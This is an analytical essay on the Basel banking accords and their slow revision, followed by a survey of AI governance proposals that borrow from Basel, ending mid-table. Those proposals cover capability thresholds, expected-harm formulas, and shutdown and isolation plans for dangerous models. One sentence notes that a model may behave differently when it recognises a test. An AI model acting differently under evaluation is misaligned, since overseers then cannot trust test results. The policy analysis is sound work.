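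Banks shared an exposure in this episode, and the zero risk weight on government debt was probably one of the causes. The rule was the same for every bank, but their holdings differed because banks in the weaker countries mostly bought large amounts of their own government's debt. The stress test was also a shared error, since supervisors in 21 countries applied the same incomplete method to 90 banks at once and then published the results as grounds for confidence.

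### Canada

No large Canadian bank failed in the crisis or needed capital from the government. Canada had adopted the Basel accords, but its supervisor had added stricter requirements. The United States had some similar ones:

| | Canada | United States | Basel minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets | 7% | 4%; 6% to count as well capitalised | 4% |
| Total capital to risk-weighted assets | 10% | 8%; 10% to count as well capitalised | 8% |
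| Limit on total leverage | Assets of at most 20 times total capital, or up to 23 with permission | Tier 1 capital of at least 4% of assets for most banks; 5% to count as well capitalised | None |

*Regulatory Constraints on Bank Leverage* (Étienne Bordeleau, Allan Crawford and Christopher Graham, Bank of Canada, 2009) argues that the cap kept Canadian banks from building up as much leverage as many foreign banks did before the crisis. This is plausible, because a cap that ignores risk weights limits the damage when banks share an error like UBS's. In Britain, the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* also supported a leverage ratio.

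The comparison with the United States weakens the argument considerably. Canada's cap counted total capital, which includes long-term debt as well as shareholders' money. A Canadian bank at the limit, with assets of 20 times its capital and seven tenths of that capital in Tier 1, would have had Tier 1 capital of 3.5% of its assets, less than the American minimum. Yet several large American banks failed or had to sell themselves. In Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson's table, which uses annual reports published before the worst of the crisis, Washington Mutual has a leverage ratio of 6.83%, the third-highest of the ten American banks. In September 2008 it became the largest bank failure in American history, after bad mortgage lending and a run by depositors. National City, at 6.23%, had to sell itself to a competitor a month later.

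Canadian banks also took fewer risks at home, partly because of mortgage insurance. Their customers had to insure any mortgage for more than 80% of a home's value, usually with a public corporation whose obligations the federal government guaranteed. Insured loans had a risk weight of zero. This arrangement exposed every Canadian bank to the same housing market and the same insurer, and it passed the risk of a housing crash to taxpayers. Canadian house prices fell only briefly, so the crisis did not test it.

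The government and the central bank also supplied a great deal of cash. Ottawa offered to buy up to C$125 billion of insured mortgages from lenders and bought about C$69 billion. *The Big Banks' Big Secret* (Macdonald 2012) estimated that support from Canadian and American public bodies peaked at C$114 billion in March 2009. Leverage limits therefore did not protect the banks from a funding freeze. The support is not evidence that the banks were insolvent, because the mortgages they sold already had government backing and they did not need the state to replace lost capital.

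In *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009), Lev Ratnovski and Rocco Huang compared the 72 largest commercial banks in OECD countries. They found that banks with a larger share of funding from depositors fared better in the turmoil, and that Canadian banks stood out more for their deposit funding than for their capital. This explanation also fits Northern Rock and Dexia, which both relied on market funding, but it fits Washington Mutual less well.

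The Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, one of Canada's five biggest banks, wrote down billions of dollars on American mortgage positions and had to raise new capital in January 2008. Canada's additions to the Basel rules had not stopped the bank from making the same mistake as UBS, though they may have limited the size of the mistake. Canada stayed in the accord while demanding more than it required, as Spain and Portugal did with conduits.

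### What case reports can and cannot establish

An inquiry can establish the order of events and what people knew. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. Managers were still adding super senior slices in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits. A researcher with only the bank's accounts could not tell this kind of honest mistake from a deliberate bet on a rescue.

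A single case can also disprove a general claim. Washington Mutual shows that a leverage limit doesn't guarantee survival, and Dexia shows the same for a high risk-weighted capital ratio. Neither case shows how often such limits help.

These cases drew attention because of their outcomes, which makes it harder to draw causal conclusions from them. Parliamentary inquiries mostly cover banks that failed. Other European banks moved to the IRB approach at about the same time as Northern Rock and had no run. Leaving them out makes Northern Rock's sequence of approval, dividend and collapse look more like cause and effect than it should. Observers chose Canada for its success, and could then pick an explanation from a long list of national peculiarities.

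Some of the investigators also had a stake in the findings. The Swiss Commission had supervised UBS throughout, required the bank to investigate itself first, and published only a 16-page summary of a confidential report. Its admission that supervisors had also missed the danger is more believable because it went against the Commission's own interest. The Treasury Committee was more independent of the FSA and took evidence from the FSA's leaders twice, but it was looking for changes to British law and had less reason to examine an international accord.

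Like the statistical studies, the inquiries had no comparison with different rules, so Romano can find support in these failures for less harmonisation and Onado for more. Britain and Switzerland were already free in 2006 to require more capital from Northern Rock and UBS, but their supervisors had not recognised the need.

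## How long the rules took to revise, 1988 to 2026

By the end of 2008 supervisors knew that banks' trading models had failed and that many banks had held too little capital and cash. The last of the international rules written in response take effect in the European Union and Britain in 2027 or later, and the Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the American version for 10 December 2026. A good deal of this time passed after the countries had agreed on the rules, although critics of harmonisation count such delays against the accord because a shared rule can change only when many countries agree.

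### From each flaw to the rule that answered it

| Flaw | Evident by | Committee's answer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I gave safe and risky business loans the same weight | 1999 | Basel II, June 2004 | EU from 2007; US final rule in December 2007 |
| VaR models missed default risk and relied on calm data | 2007–08 | Extra charges, July 2009 | In use by 2013 |
| No minimum for cash or stable funding; no international leverage ratio | 2007–08 | Basel III, December 2010 | In stages, mostly 2013–19 |
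| The trading-book rules still rested on the 1996 framework | 2007–08 | New market-risk rules, 2016, revised 2019 | EU 2027; UK 2027–28; US vote pending |
| Banks' credit models gave low or widely differing figures | 2008–13 | Limits on models and an output floor, December 2017 | EU 2025; UK 2027; US vote pending |
| Government debt needed no capital | 2010–12 | None | – |

Most of the dates in the third column come from the Basel Committee's history of its own work. Basel II took five years from first proposal to published text, including long consultations with banks. By the time the American agencies issued their version, the crisis had exposed weaknesses in both Basel II and the accord it replaced.

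Basel III came much faster. In September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed, the Committee issued principles for managing cash and funding. In July 2009 it raised requirements for complex securitisations, off-balance-sheet vehicles and trading positions. It settled the design of Basel III a year later and published the full text in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman's collapse. The new accord required more capital and made more of it shareholders' money. It also added:

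- a buffer above the minimum, which restricts a bank's dividends if the bank dips into it;
- a second buffer that supervisors can raise during credit booms and release in a downturn, which gives them some of the discretion that Daníelsson and colleagues had asked for in 2001;
- a leverage ratio;
- a requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress, and a longer-term ratio aimed at the kind of funding mismatch that ruined Northern Rock;
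- extra capital for the banks whose failure would do most damage.

The Committee postponed the hardest question, which was how far to trust banks' own models. It published new trading-book rules in 2016 and, according to the Bundesbank, a revised version in January 2019. After similar revisions, it finalized the rules for lending in December 2017.

### The 2017 output floor

At the height of the crisis, many investors and other observers stopped believing banks' risk-weighted ratios, and the Committee's later tests found that models produced very different results for the same assets. The December 2017 package therefore restricted what banks could model and added an output floor. According to Euromoney's *The History of Bank Capital Requirements*, a bank's requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount required under the standardised approach.

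Take three banks with identical assets and risk-weighted assets of €100 million under the standardised approach:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets from the bank's models | €50 million | €65 million | €90 million |
| Risk-weighted assets after the floor | €72.5 million | €72.5 million | €90 million |
| Capital at 8%, before the floor | €4.0 million | €5.2 million | €7.2 million |
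| Capital at 8%, after the floor | €5.8 million | €5.8 million | €7.2 million |

The floor raises the lowest figures without changing those of cautious banks. This narrows the range in the right way if low estimates come from a bias like the one Behn and colleagues found in Germany, since no bank can now use its models to save more than 27.5%. The floor also protects against errors that all the models share, such as those caused by using data from a calm period.

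But Banks A and B now have the same requirement, and neither can lower it by changing its models a little. The weights in the standardised approach now determine which of two assets requires less capital. If one of those weights is too low, the floor gives both banks the same reason to buy that asset. The floor has no effect on an asset with a zero weight, because 72.5% of zero is zero.

The Committee responded to unreliable models largely with a more uniform formula. This reduces the danger that individual banks understate their risks, but it makes the rules depend more on a single set of official judgements.

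### The American plans of 2023 and 2026

The United States has gone further than the Committee in replacing credit models but has been among the slowest to finish revising its rules. In July 2023 its regulators proposed a version of the final Basel III package that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by a double-digit percentage, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to seek comment on a replacement.

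The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) describes changes under which the largest banks would calculate their risk-weighted assets once instead of twice. Fixed weights, based on facts such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home, would replace internal models for credit risk. A formula based on income and expenses would set the capital charge for operational risk. Banks could still use models for trading. They would also assess for themselves which business borrowers count as investment grade, because US law forbids regulators to rely on credit ratings.

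Staff estimated that the proposals would cut the largest banks' requirement for common equity, the strictest form of capital, by 2.4%. Planned changes to stress tests would bring the cut to 4.8%, so a bank that needed $100 billion of common equity would need $95.2 billion. The proposals, the stress test changes and an earlier relaxation of the leverage ratio would together lower Tier 1 requirements across the banking system by about $117 billion.

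Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that abolishing credit models was the plan's largest departure from the accord and made American requirements higher than those abroad. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the plan, counted more than 20 material departures that made it looser than the accord. Both can be right, because the plan is stricter than Basel on lending models and looser in many other areas.

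Barr's most telling example concerns trading. The accord uses the standardised approach to limit how far a bank's model can reduce the requirement. The American plan drops that limit and makes the standardised figure a ceiling, so the bank always uses the lower figure. If the standardised approach produced a charge of $100 million, a bank whose model produced $50 million would use $50 million, while a bank whose model produced $130 million would use $100 million. This is a weak safeguard given the evidence that banks short of capital understate their trading risk.

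He also objected to having one calculation instead of two, since one method may catch risks that the other misses. This applies the argument for model diversity within a single bank. He added that supporters of the weaker leverage ratio had said it would matter little because the risk-weighted rules were strong, and that the board was now relaxing those rules too.

Comments closed in June. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected final rules that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*. The vote is set for 10 December, nine years after the Committee finished the package.

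### Europe and Britain wait for Washington

| | Lending and operational risk | Trading book |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee's start date | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| European Union | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027, after two postponements |
| United Kingdom | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; internal models 1 January 2028 |
| United States | Final vote scheduled for 10 December 2026 | Final vote scheduled for 10 December 2026 |

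The EU's second postponement, in June 2025, was the last that its law allowed, according to the European Commission. To delay the rules' effect further, the Commission adopted temporary changes on 4 June 2026, including a multiplier to cancel the increase for banks whose capital requirements would rise under the new rules. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules* attributes the changes to delays in other major jurisdictions, which would have put European banks at a disadvantage in global markets. The EBA (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the member states' governments were still examining the changes in August. If they do not block the changes, European banks will apply the new formulas in 2027 without having to hold all of the capital that the formulas require.

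The Prudential Regulation Authority published most of Britain's final rules in January 2026, in *PS1/26* (2026). It delayed the rules for trading models because moving before other major jurisdictions risked extra burdens and complexity for British institutions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026). The delay required a change in the law.

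### Four causes of delay

Critics of harmonisation stress the need for consensus as a cause of slow revision, and it clearly matters. Romano argues that updating a worldwide rule is slow because so many countries must take part. The Committee has grown from the Group of Ten to 45 institutions in 28 jurisdictions, but size alone does not explain the pace. The Committee admitted many new members in 2009 and still finished the main text of Basel III by the end of 2010, while the smaller Committee had taken five years over Basel II. Countries agreed faster while the crisis frightened them than after it had passed.

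National champions, the large banks that governments like to protect, affected the content as well as the timing. Romano describes three doubtful items that countries had wanted to count as capital:

- deferred tax assets, which are future tax savings that are worth little if a bank stops making profits, for Japanese banks;
- mortgage servicing rights, the right to collect mortgage payments for a fee, for American banks;
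- minority stakes in other financial institutions, for French and German banks.

Basel III kept all three and limited each to the same percentage of capital. US banks have had to deduct servicing rights, the American item, from their capital above a limit, so $100 of these rights used up $100 of capital. The 2026 plan would replace the deduction with a risk weight of 250%, so $100 of rights would need $20 of capital at the 8% ratio. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, reminded the board that banks had lost significant sums on these rights in the financial crisis.

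Bank lobbying is easiest to see at the national stage. Large American banks campaigned hard against the 2023 plan because it would have raised their capital requirements so much, according to 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026), a Chinese press report. The planned large increase later became a small cut. Lobbying was probably one reason, but Bowman, who had a different view of how much capital banks needed, had also replaced Barr as vice chair.

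Domestic law-making added more steps. The American ban on using credit ratings prevented regulators from simply copying the Basel text. Three federal agencies had to agree on a proposal, publish it and consider comments, and they did so twice. The EU and Britain had to pass legal acts both to adopt the rules and to postpone them.

### What the revisions left alone

Romano notes that neither the 2009 repairs nor Basel III removed the lower weight on home mortgages or the central role of risk weights. Regulators did raise the capital required for some mortgages, and the American plan distinguishes loans by their size relative to the home's value. But banks everywhere still need less capital to lend to homeowners than to companies, and she blames this shared incentive for spreading the crisis. Goodhart and Wagner also complained in 2012 that Basel III ignored how alike banks had become. None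 of its requirements increases with the number of other banks holding the same assets.

The rules also kept the zero risk weight on government debt, even after Greece's creditors took losses. The main check on it is now the leverage ratio, which the United States has relaxed.

Basel II let national supervisors decide whether to give their own government's bonds a zero risk weight, so the need for consensus is a poor excuse for keeping it. Any country could have dropped it alone, but governments had little wish to make their own borrowing more expensive.

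### Romano's remedy

Romano would keep the accord but let countries depart from it with other members' approval. Those members would review each proposed departure, monitor the effects of any they approved, and withdraw permission if it increased the risk to the global system. In her example, a country replaces risk weights with a simple leverage ratio and a requirement that banks issue debt that ranks behind other creditors' claims. She also wants the Committee to reassess and update its standards at regular intervals.

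She expects that banks under different rules would have less reason to make the same mistake, and that regulators could see which rules worked better. Within a country, regulators could even assign rules at random. As a precedent, she cites an SEC trial that began in 2004 and lifted limits on short selling, or betting that prices will fall, for some shares but not others. The harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the SEC changed the rule. Where banks would object to unequal treatment, regulators could instead compare countries, for instance to see whether American limits on banks' trading work better than the British practice of separating household banking from riskier business.

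Since 2012 the Basel Committee has run peer reviews of how its members apply the standards, and Romano's proposal could build on these. Reviewers check how closely a country's rules follow the Basel text, and many countries have moved their rules closer to it as a result. Romano would have reviewers assess instead whether a departure from the text is dangerous.

That question may be too hard to answer. Romano herself cites a survey that found ten definitions of systemic risk and 31 ways to measure it, and she argues that no measure stays reliable for long. Reviewers would need a reliable measure to decide which departures to forbid. Waiting for results would not help much either. The SEC could learn from its trial because share prices change every day, but banking crises are rare. If a departure raised the yearly chance of a crisis from 2% to 3%, the expected number over twenty years would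 rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and nobody could tell that difference from luck.

### The case for a common rule

The older objection to national departures is that governments that care about their banks' market share are tempted to ask for less capital than other countries do. Barr fears that the weaker American version could set off a "race to the bottom" abroad. There is already some support for this fear in Europe, where the Commission softened its trading rules before the United States had finished its own. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) reports that uncertainty about other countries' final rules was one of the Commission's reasons.

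Romano's review process is meant to stop such a race, but the Committee cannot compel anyone. Bowman told the board that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part at all. Reviewing departures one at a time might also miss the problem. Barr accepted that each American departure could perhaps be justified on its own, but objected to their combined effect.

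The Basel standards are minimums, so countries are already free to set stricter rules, as Spain, Portugal and Canada did before the crisis. A new right to depart from the accord would therefore matter mainly for rules that are looser or that measure risk differently. Rules that measure risk differently could add useful diversity, but a government that wanted lower requirements would have a strong incentive to present its plan as a different way of measuring risk.

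Different rules also cost banks money, because a bank that trades in London, Frankfurt and New York may need three sets of models, data and reports for the same positions. The British regulator gave that kind of burden as a reason to wait. Romano replies that supervisors can cooperate without identical rules, as securities regulators do through formal information-sharing agreements. This reply addresses the concern about cooperation better than the concern about cost.

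The strongest evidence for harmonisation is the agreement reached after the 2008 crisis. Within 27 months, governments that had long competed for banking business agreed to raise their capital requirements together, and each could tell its banks that foreign rivals would face the same increase. American politicians had wanted an accord in the 1980s so that foreign banks would face the same requirements as their own. Separate national reforms might have been quicker in some places, but a country with a large financial centre would have had more reason to avoid raising its requirements.

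The Basel Committee's members have since become less united. Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's FSA, writes in *The Basel Consensus Is Cracking* (Basis Point Insight) that they jointly called for Basel III to take effect "in full and consistently" while disagreeing about whether the rules were already too strict.

### How much of the delay came from harmonisation

The trading-book rules are the slowest of the reforms, and for the EU the time divides as follows:

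| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the first losses to a new international standard | August 2007 to January 2016 | 8 years 5 months |
| The Committee revises its standard | January 2016 to January 2019 | 3 years |
| Wait until the Committee's start date | January 2019 to January 2023 | 4 years |
| Further delay in the EU | January 2023 to January 2027 | 4 years |

The Committee spent about 11 of these 19 years writing the rule. For the other eight, the EU had a finished text that it could have put into law.

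Even the Committee's share is not all due to harmonisation, because national authorities could act before the Committee did. Switzerland imposed a leverage ratio on its two largest banks in late 2008, two years before Basel III, but most countries took no such step. Romano suggests that American regulators may have been slow to act on subprime mortgages before the crisis partly because they knew how cumbersome it was to change an international standard. Her other explanations seem stronger: home ownership had political support, subprime loans had performed well for years, and the Federal Reserve preferred to deal with the aftermath of a bubble rather than burst it.

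Regulators are also slow to revise rules that they can change without agreement from other countries. The $1 billion trading threshold that the American agencies set in 1996 was still in place in 2026, when they proposed to raise it to $5 billion, according to Gayed. In 2015 the Federal Reserve adopted an extra capital charge for the largest banks, based on a score. Short-term market funding was supposed to account for a fifth of that score, but it accounted for about 30% from the start, and the board proposed a correction in 2026. These problems were smaller than a failed risk model, so there was less pressure to fix them.

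Harmonisation added one kind of delay that separate national rules would not have caused. Because Britain and the United States were adopting versions of the same trading standard, British regulators risked a second round of changes if they acted before seeing the American text. But separate rules would not have removed the fear of losing business to foreign banks, which the European Commission gave as its main reason for delay.

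ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland among the countries that had implemented the framework by early 2026, while Britain and the United States had not. All eight countries were bound by the same accord and faced the same foreign competition, so much of the difference must come from decisions made in London and Washington.

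## What writers on AI governance have taken from Basel

AI companies and governments already share some thresholds for dangerous AI, but they have agreed on much less than the Basel Committee's members have for banks. Writers on AI governance who look to banking mostly treat the Basel accords as a model to copy or adapt, and hardly anyone has argued in print that the accords are a warning.

### What AI safety rules already share

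At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company chose its own, and most defined capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies in December 2025.

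Some thresholds are also in law:

| Law | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ computing operations used in training | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

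The act presumes that a model above the EU's threshold poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it and report serious incidents. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the act's toughest rules for high-risk systems, some until 2028 (Paech, 2026, *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*). Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

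The American figures define what counts as a catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the New York law counts harm from a single incident with certain causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

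California and New York share a definition of catastrophic harm but let each company decide how to measure the risk of it. As Anterola and colleagues point out, SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a common standard. This is like the Basel Committee defining bank failure and letting each bank decide how much capital it needs to prevent one.

### Basel as a model

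A case study of the accords, written to inform possible standards for AI and biosecurity, draws mostly encouraging lessons. Its author attributes the accords' spread to patient consensus-building, a clearly defined problem and a small founding group that represented most of the world's banking capital. The author also argues that a standard can start out imperfect if its drafters keep improving it. But the author does not favour rushing into a Basel-like standard for AI, because people agree too little about the dangers, whereas the founders of the accords had earlier banking failures to persuade them.

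These lessons explain more about how a standard spreads than about whether it works. Basel I spread around the world, along with its loophole for conduits. Improving a standard gradually can also take a long time, as it did with the trading-book rules.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the rules that followed the crisis and applies them to models that AI companies use internally:

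| Basel III | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital that rises with risk | More testing, audits and isolation for riskier models |
| Extra requirements for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important AI companies |
| A buffer that rises in credit booms | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge |
| Public disclosure | Published computing use, test results and incident counts |
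| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Central banks' technical expertise | Regulators who can check companies' claims themselves |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Basel III sorts the most important banks into five tiers and keeps the top one empty to deter any bank from growing into it.

Mehta's counterpart to risk-weighted assets estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

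score = training computing power × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, scores 4 × 10²⁶. If its developer isolates it and cuts its reach to 0.01, the score falls to 8 × 10²⁴. A model needs more safeguards if its score is high, if experts have tested it for too few hours, or if it behaves inconsistently under attack. An hour of testing with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with only ordinary user access.

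The requirements also tighten when the leading companies' combined score rises quickly and relax when the rise slows. Mehta expects this to reduce racing and to make it harder for companies to time releases to stay just below a fixed threshold. But relaxing the requirements is safe only if the danger comes from the speed of progress, and a model that can break into a company's network can still do so after progress slows.

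Measuring autonomy against the industry's leader creates another gap, because no company's figure changes if every company's models become twice as autonomous. Goodhart and Wagner's proposal to rank banks by similarity had the same weakness. Mehta partly closes both gaps by allowing controls to tighten immediately in response to a result on a preset test of dangerous capabilities.

Mehta lists shared test suites, training data and cloud providers among the channels through which AI companies could fail together. Yet Mehta's proposal relies on a standing set of tests to measure how robustly models behave. To stop companies gaming the scores, every assessor would also take the values for autonomy and reach from the same tables, much as the 2017 output floor made banks rely on the standardised approach. Companies would publish their own estimate next to the standard one, which would at least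 make disagreements visible.

Mehta admits that the analogy has limits. No accounting identity exists for checking an AI company's safety, and no lender of last resort could step in once a misaligned system had spread. AI capabilities also change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last years.

### Rules that follow disasters

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. They argue that lasting regimes have usually followed disasters, as nuclear safety conventions followed Chernobyl and Basel III followed the financial crisis. They think binding global rules for AI are close to impossible at present, largely because the United States and China put national advantage first. They want governments to draft treaties now and give AI safety institutes formal powers for a crisis,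 so that countries can act before attention fades.

Banking history supports much of this. The Committee was set up in response to a bank failure, and it could produce Basel III quickly partly because it already existed. But Basel II followed no comparable disaster, and the crisis of 2007–09 struck banks that were already subject to international rules. Rules written after a disaster can also fit that disaster too closely. Many European banks, for example, now calculate stressed VaR from the prices of 2008–09. Drafting a treaty before an AI disaster would avoid haste, but the drafters would have to guess what the disaster will be.

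Wilkinson and colleagues note that in 2008 all major economies were suffering at once and experts understood how the crisis spread. An AI disaster might harm one country much more than others, or its causes might be disputed, and either would make agreement harder.

Paech, a professor of financial law, calls the response to the 2008 financial crisis the closest thing to a manual for governing the digital economy. But bank supervisors could agree on stability as a goal, whereas governments have conflicting aims on privacy, competition and free expression. He would therefore bind countries to cooperate where their interests match and accept lasting differences elsewhere.

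### Few warnings in print

Few writers use Basel to warn against adopting global AI rules early, and the closest examples raise different objections. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) describes the accords as an attempt at international "algorithmic legislation" and questions whether their arithmetic can deal realistically with losses from fraud or lawsuits. This objection to crude formulas would apply even if only one country used them. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* warns that AI auditing could repeat the conflict of interest in credit ratings, which could also arise under purely national rules.

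While chairing the Basel Committee, Pablo Hernández de Cos proposed financial regulation as a blueprint for regulating AI. The technology news site Verdict reported that some experts doubted it would suit AI.

The lack of a published warning is weak evidence that the accords hold no danger for AI. Mehta and the Chatham House paper both use the post-2008 reforms as their example, so they have little reason to cover what the earlier accords contributed to the crisis. Anyone who wants to argue that the accords do hold a danger for AI has to start from work on banks, such as Romano's.

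### Anterola's case for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for common AI thresholds. They define harmonisation as a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company may set a stricter threshold.

Their main argument is that thresholds that can't be compared encourage a race to the bottom. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on the expected harm, OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, and Anthropic dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. One company can therefore release a model with weak safeguards while claiming to keep much the same promises as its competitors, who then feel pressure to do the same. American bankers made a similar complaint about Japanese banks in the 1980s.

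Two releases in April 2026 illustrate the inconsistency. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same hacking test, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber risk. The comparison does not show a race, because Anterola and colleagues have no evidence that either company weakened its safeguards in response to the other.

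### The expected-harm formula

To put different thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

- N is the number of attempts in a year.
- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- h is the average harm from a success.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm each time, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public, would add 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Finally, they multiply by a figure for how easily attackers can get at the model:

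| Who can use the model | Exposure relative to public access, for ransomware | Extra ransomware harm a year | Extra harm a year, all ten kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a downloadable copy | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
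| Vetted customers | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The formula is valuable because it makes a company's assumptions visible. It also shows why a threshold should depend on both who can use a model and what the model can do. To bring the $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a developer would have to limit attackers to about 1.5% of the access that public release would give them.

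The dollar figures are much weaker than the structure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exposure figures themselves. They fitted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to a worldwide total of $500 billion a year, but that total could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also compare a yearly total, mostly from many small crimes, with a legal limit of $1 billion for a single incident.

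Small changes in the assumptions can have large effects. The $12 billion counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the extra harm would be $32 billion. The 60% comes from a simulated attack, but multiplying the chances of success at each step of a real one gives 8.4%, a discrepancy that Anterola and colleagues do not resolve. At 8.4%, the $12 billion would fall to $1.7 billion. A company free to choose its own inputs could therefore report almost any result, which is a strong argument for a shared procedure. But if every company used the same wrong input, all their estimates would be wrong together.

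The proposed floor for cyberattacks does not use the dollar figures. A model reaches it by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed budget of computation. No model before 2026 had done this. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. To keep one lucky run from being enough, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they use, a single success always meets that condition. A model that can complete the attack may also stay below the floor by chance, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs.

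### A floor for AI research and a blank for biology

Anterola and colleagues think companies could adopt a common floor now for models that speed up AI research. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months, as measured by an index of many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores rose by 43.6 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and well short of five times.

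The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's threshold, which Anterola and colleagues chose because it was the least demanding of the three leading companies' thresholds and so the easiest for all of them to accept. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, with the extra speed plausibly due to automation. A doubled pace adds as much extra progress in a year as a fivefold pace does in three months, but Anthropic's threshold would alert a company to a slower, longer acceleration. Competitors tend to agree on the loosest version of a rule, as they did when Basel III kept counting each country's favourite doubtful item as capital.

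Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological weapons. The three companies describe their lower thresholds in similar words, but nobody can fill in the formula because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of N, P or h. An attacker must also get through several stages, some of which need laboratory skill more than information. If the chance of success were 50% at the planning stage and 1% for everything after it, a model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%.

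Other companies have not confirmed any test that measures the whole sequence. The closest are Anthropic's trials with human participants. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

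The Basel Committee set a single number for the mortgage correlation despite similar disagreement. Anterola and colleagues leave their own number blank and list the measurements needed to fill it in. This leaves companies without a common biological floor, but it also avoids turning a guess into a standard.

### A common floor and a common method

A common floor and a common method carry different risks, and rules can have one without the other:

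| | Required level | Method of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Basel risk-weighted capital | Common minimum | Common weights and formulas |
| Seoul commitments | Each company's own | Each company's own |
| California and New York | Common definition of catastrophe | Each company's own |
| Wasi and colleagues | Each country's own | Common |
| Anterola and colleagues | Common minimum | Common |

In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose machine-readable labels that would report a model's bias, energy use and sources of training data by the same method everywhere, while each country kept its own legal limits. Mistakes in these measures would probably do less damage than mistakes in a test for catastrophic risk.

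Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, describes the Basel framework as a "common minimum global baseline" that countries can and should exceed, as some did before the crisis. This minimum did not stop anyone from being more careful, though competition put those who were at a disadvantage. The problem that critics see in Basel has more to do with the common method of measuring risk, which can spread one mistake to every bank.

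Suppose three AI companies have models that would succeed in 30% of real attacks, and a common floor requires extra safeguards at 20%:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the company's own test | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Result of a shared test that finds half the true rate | 15% | 15% | 15% |

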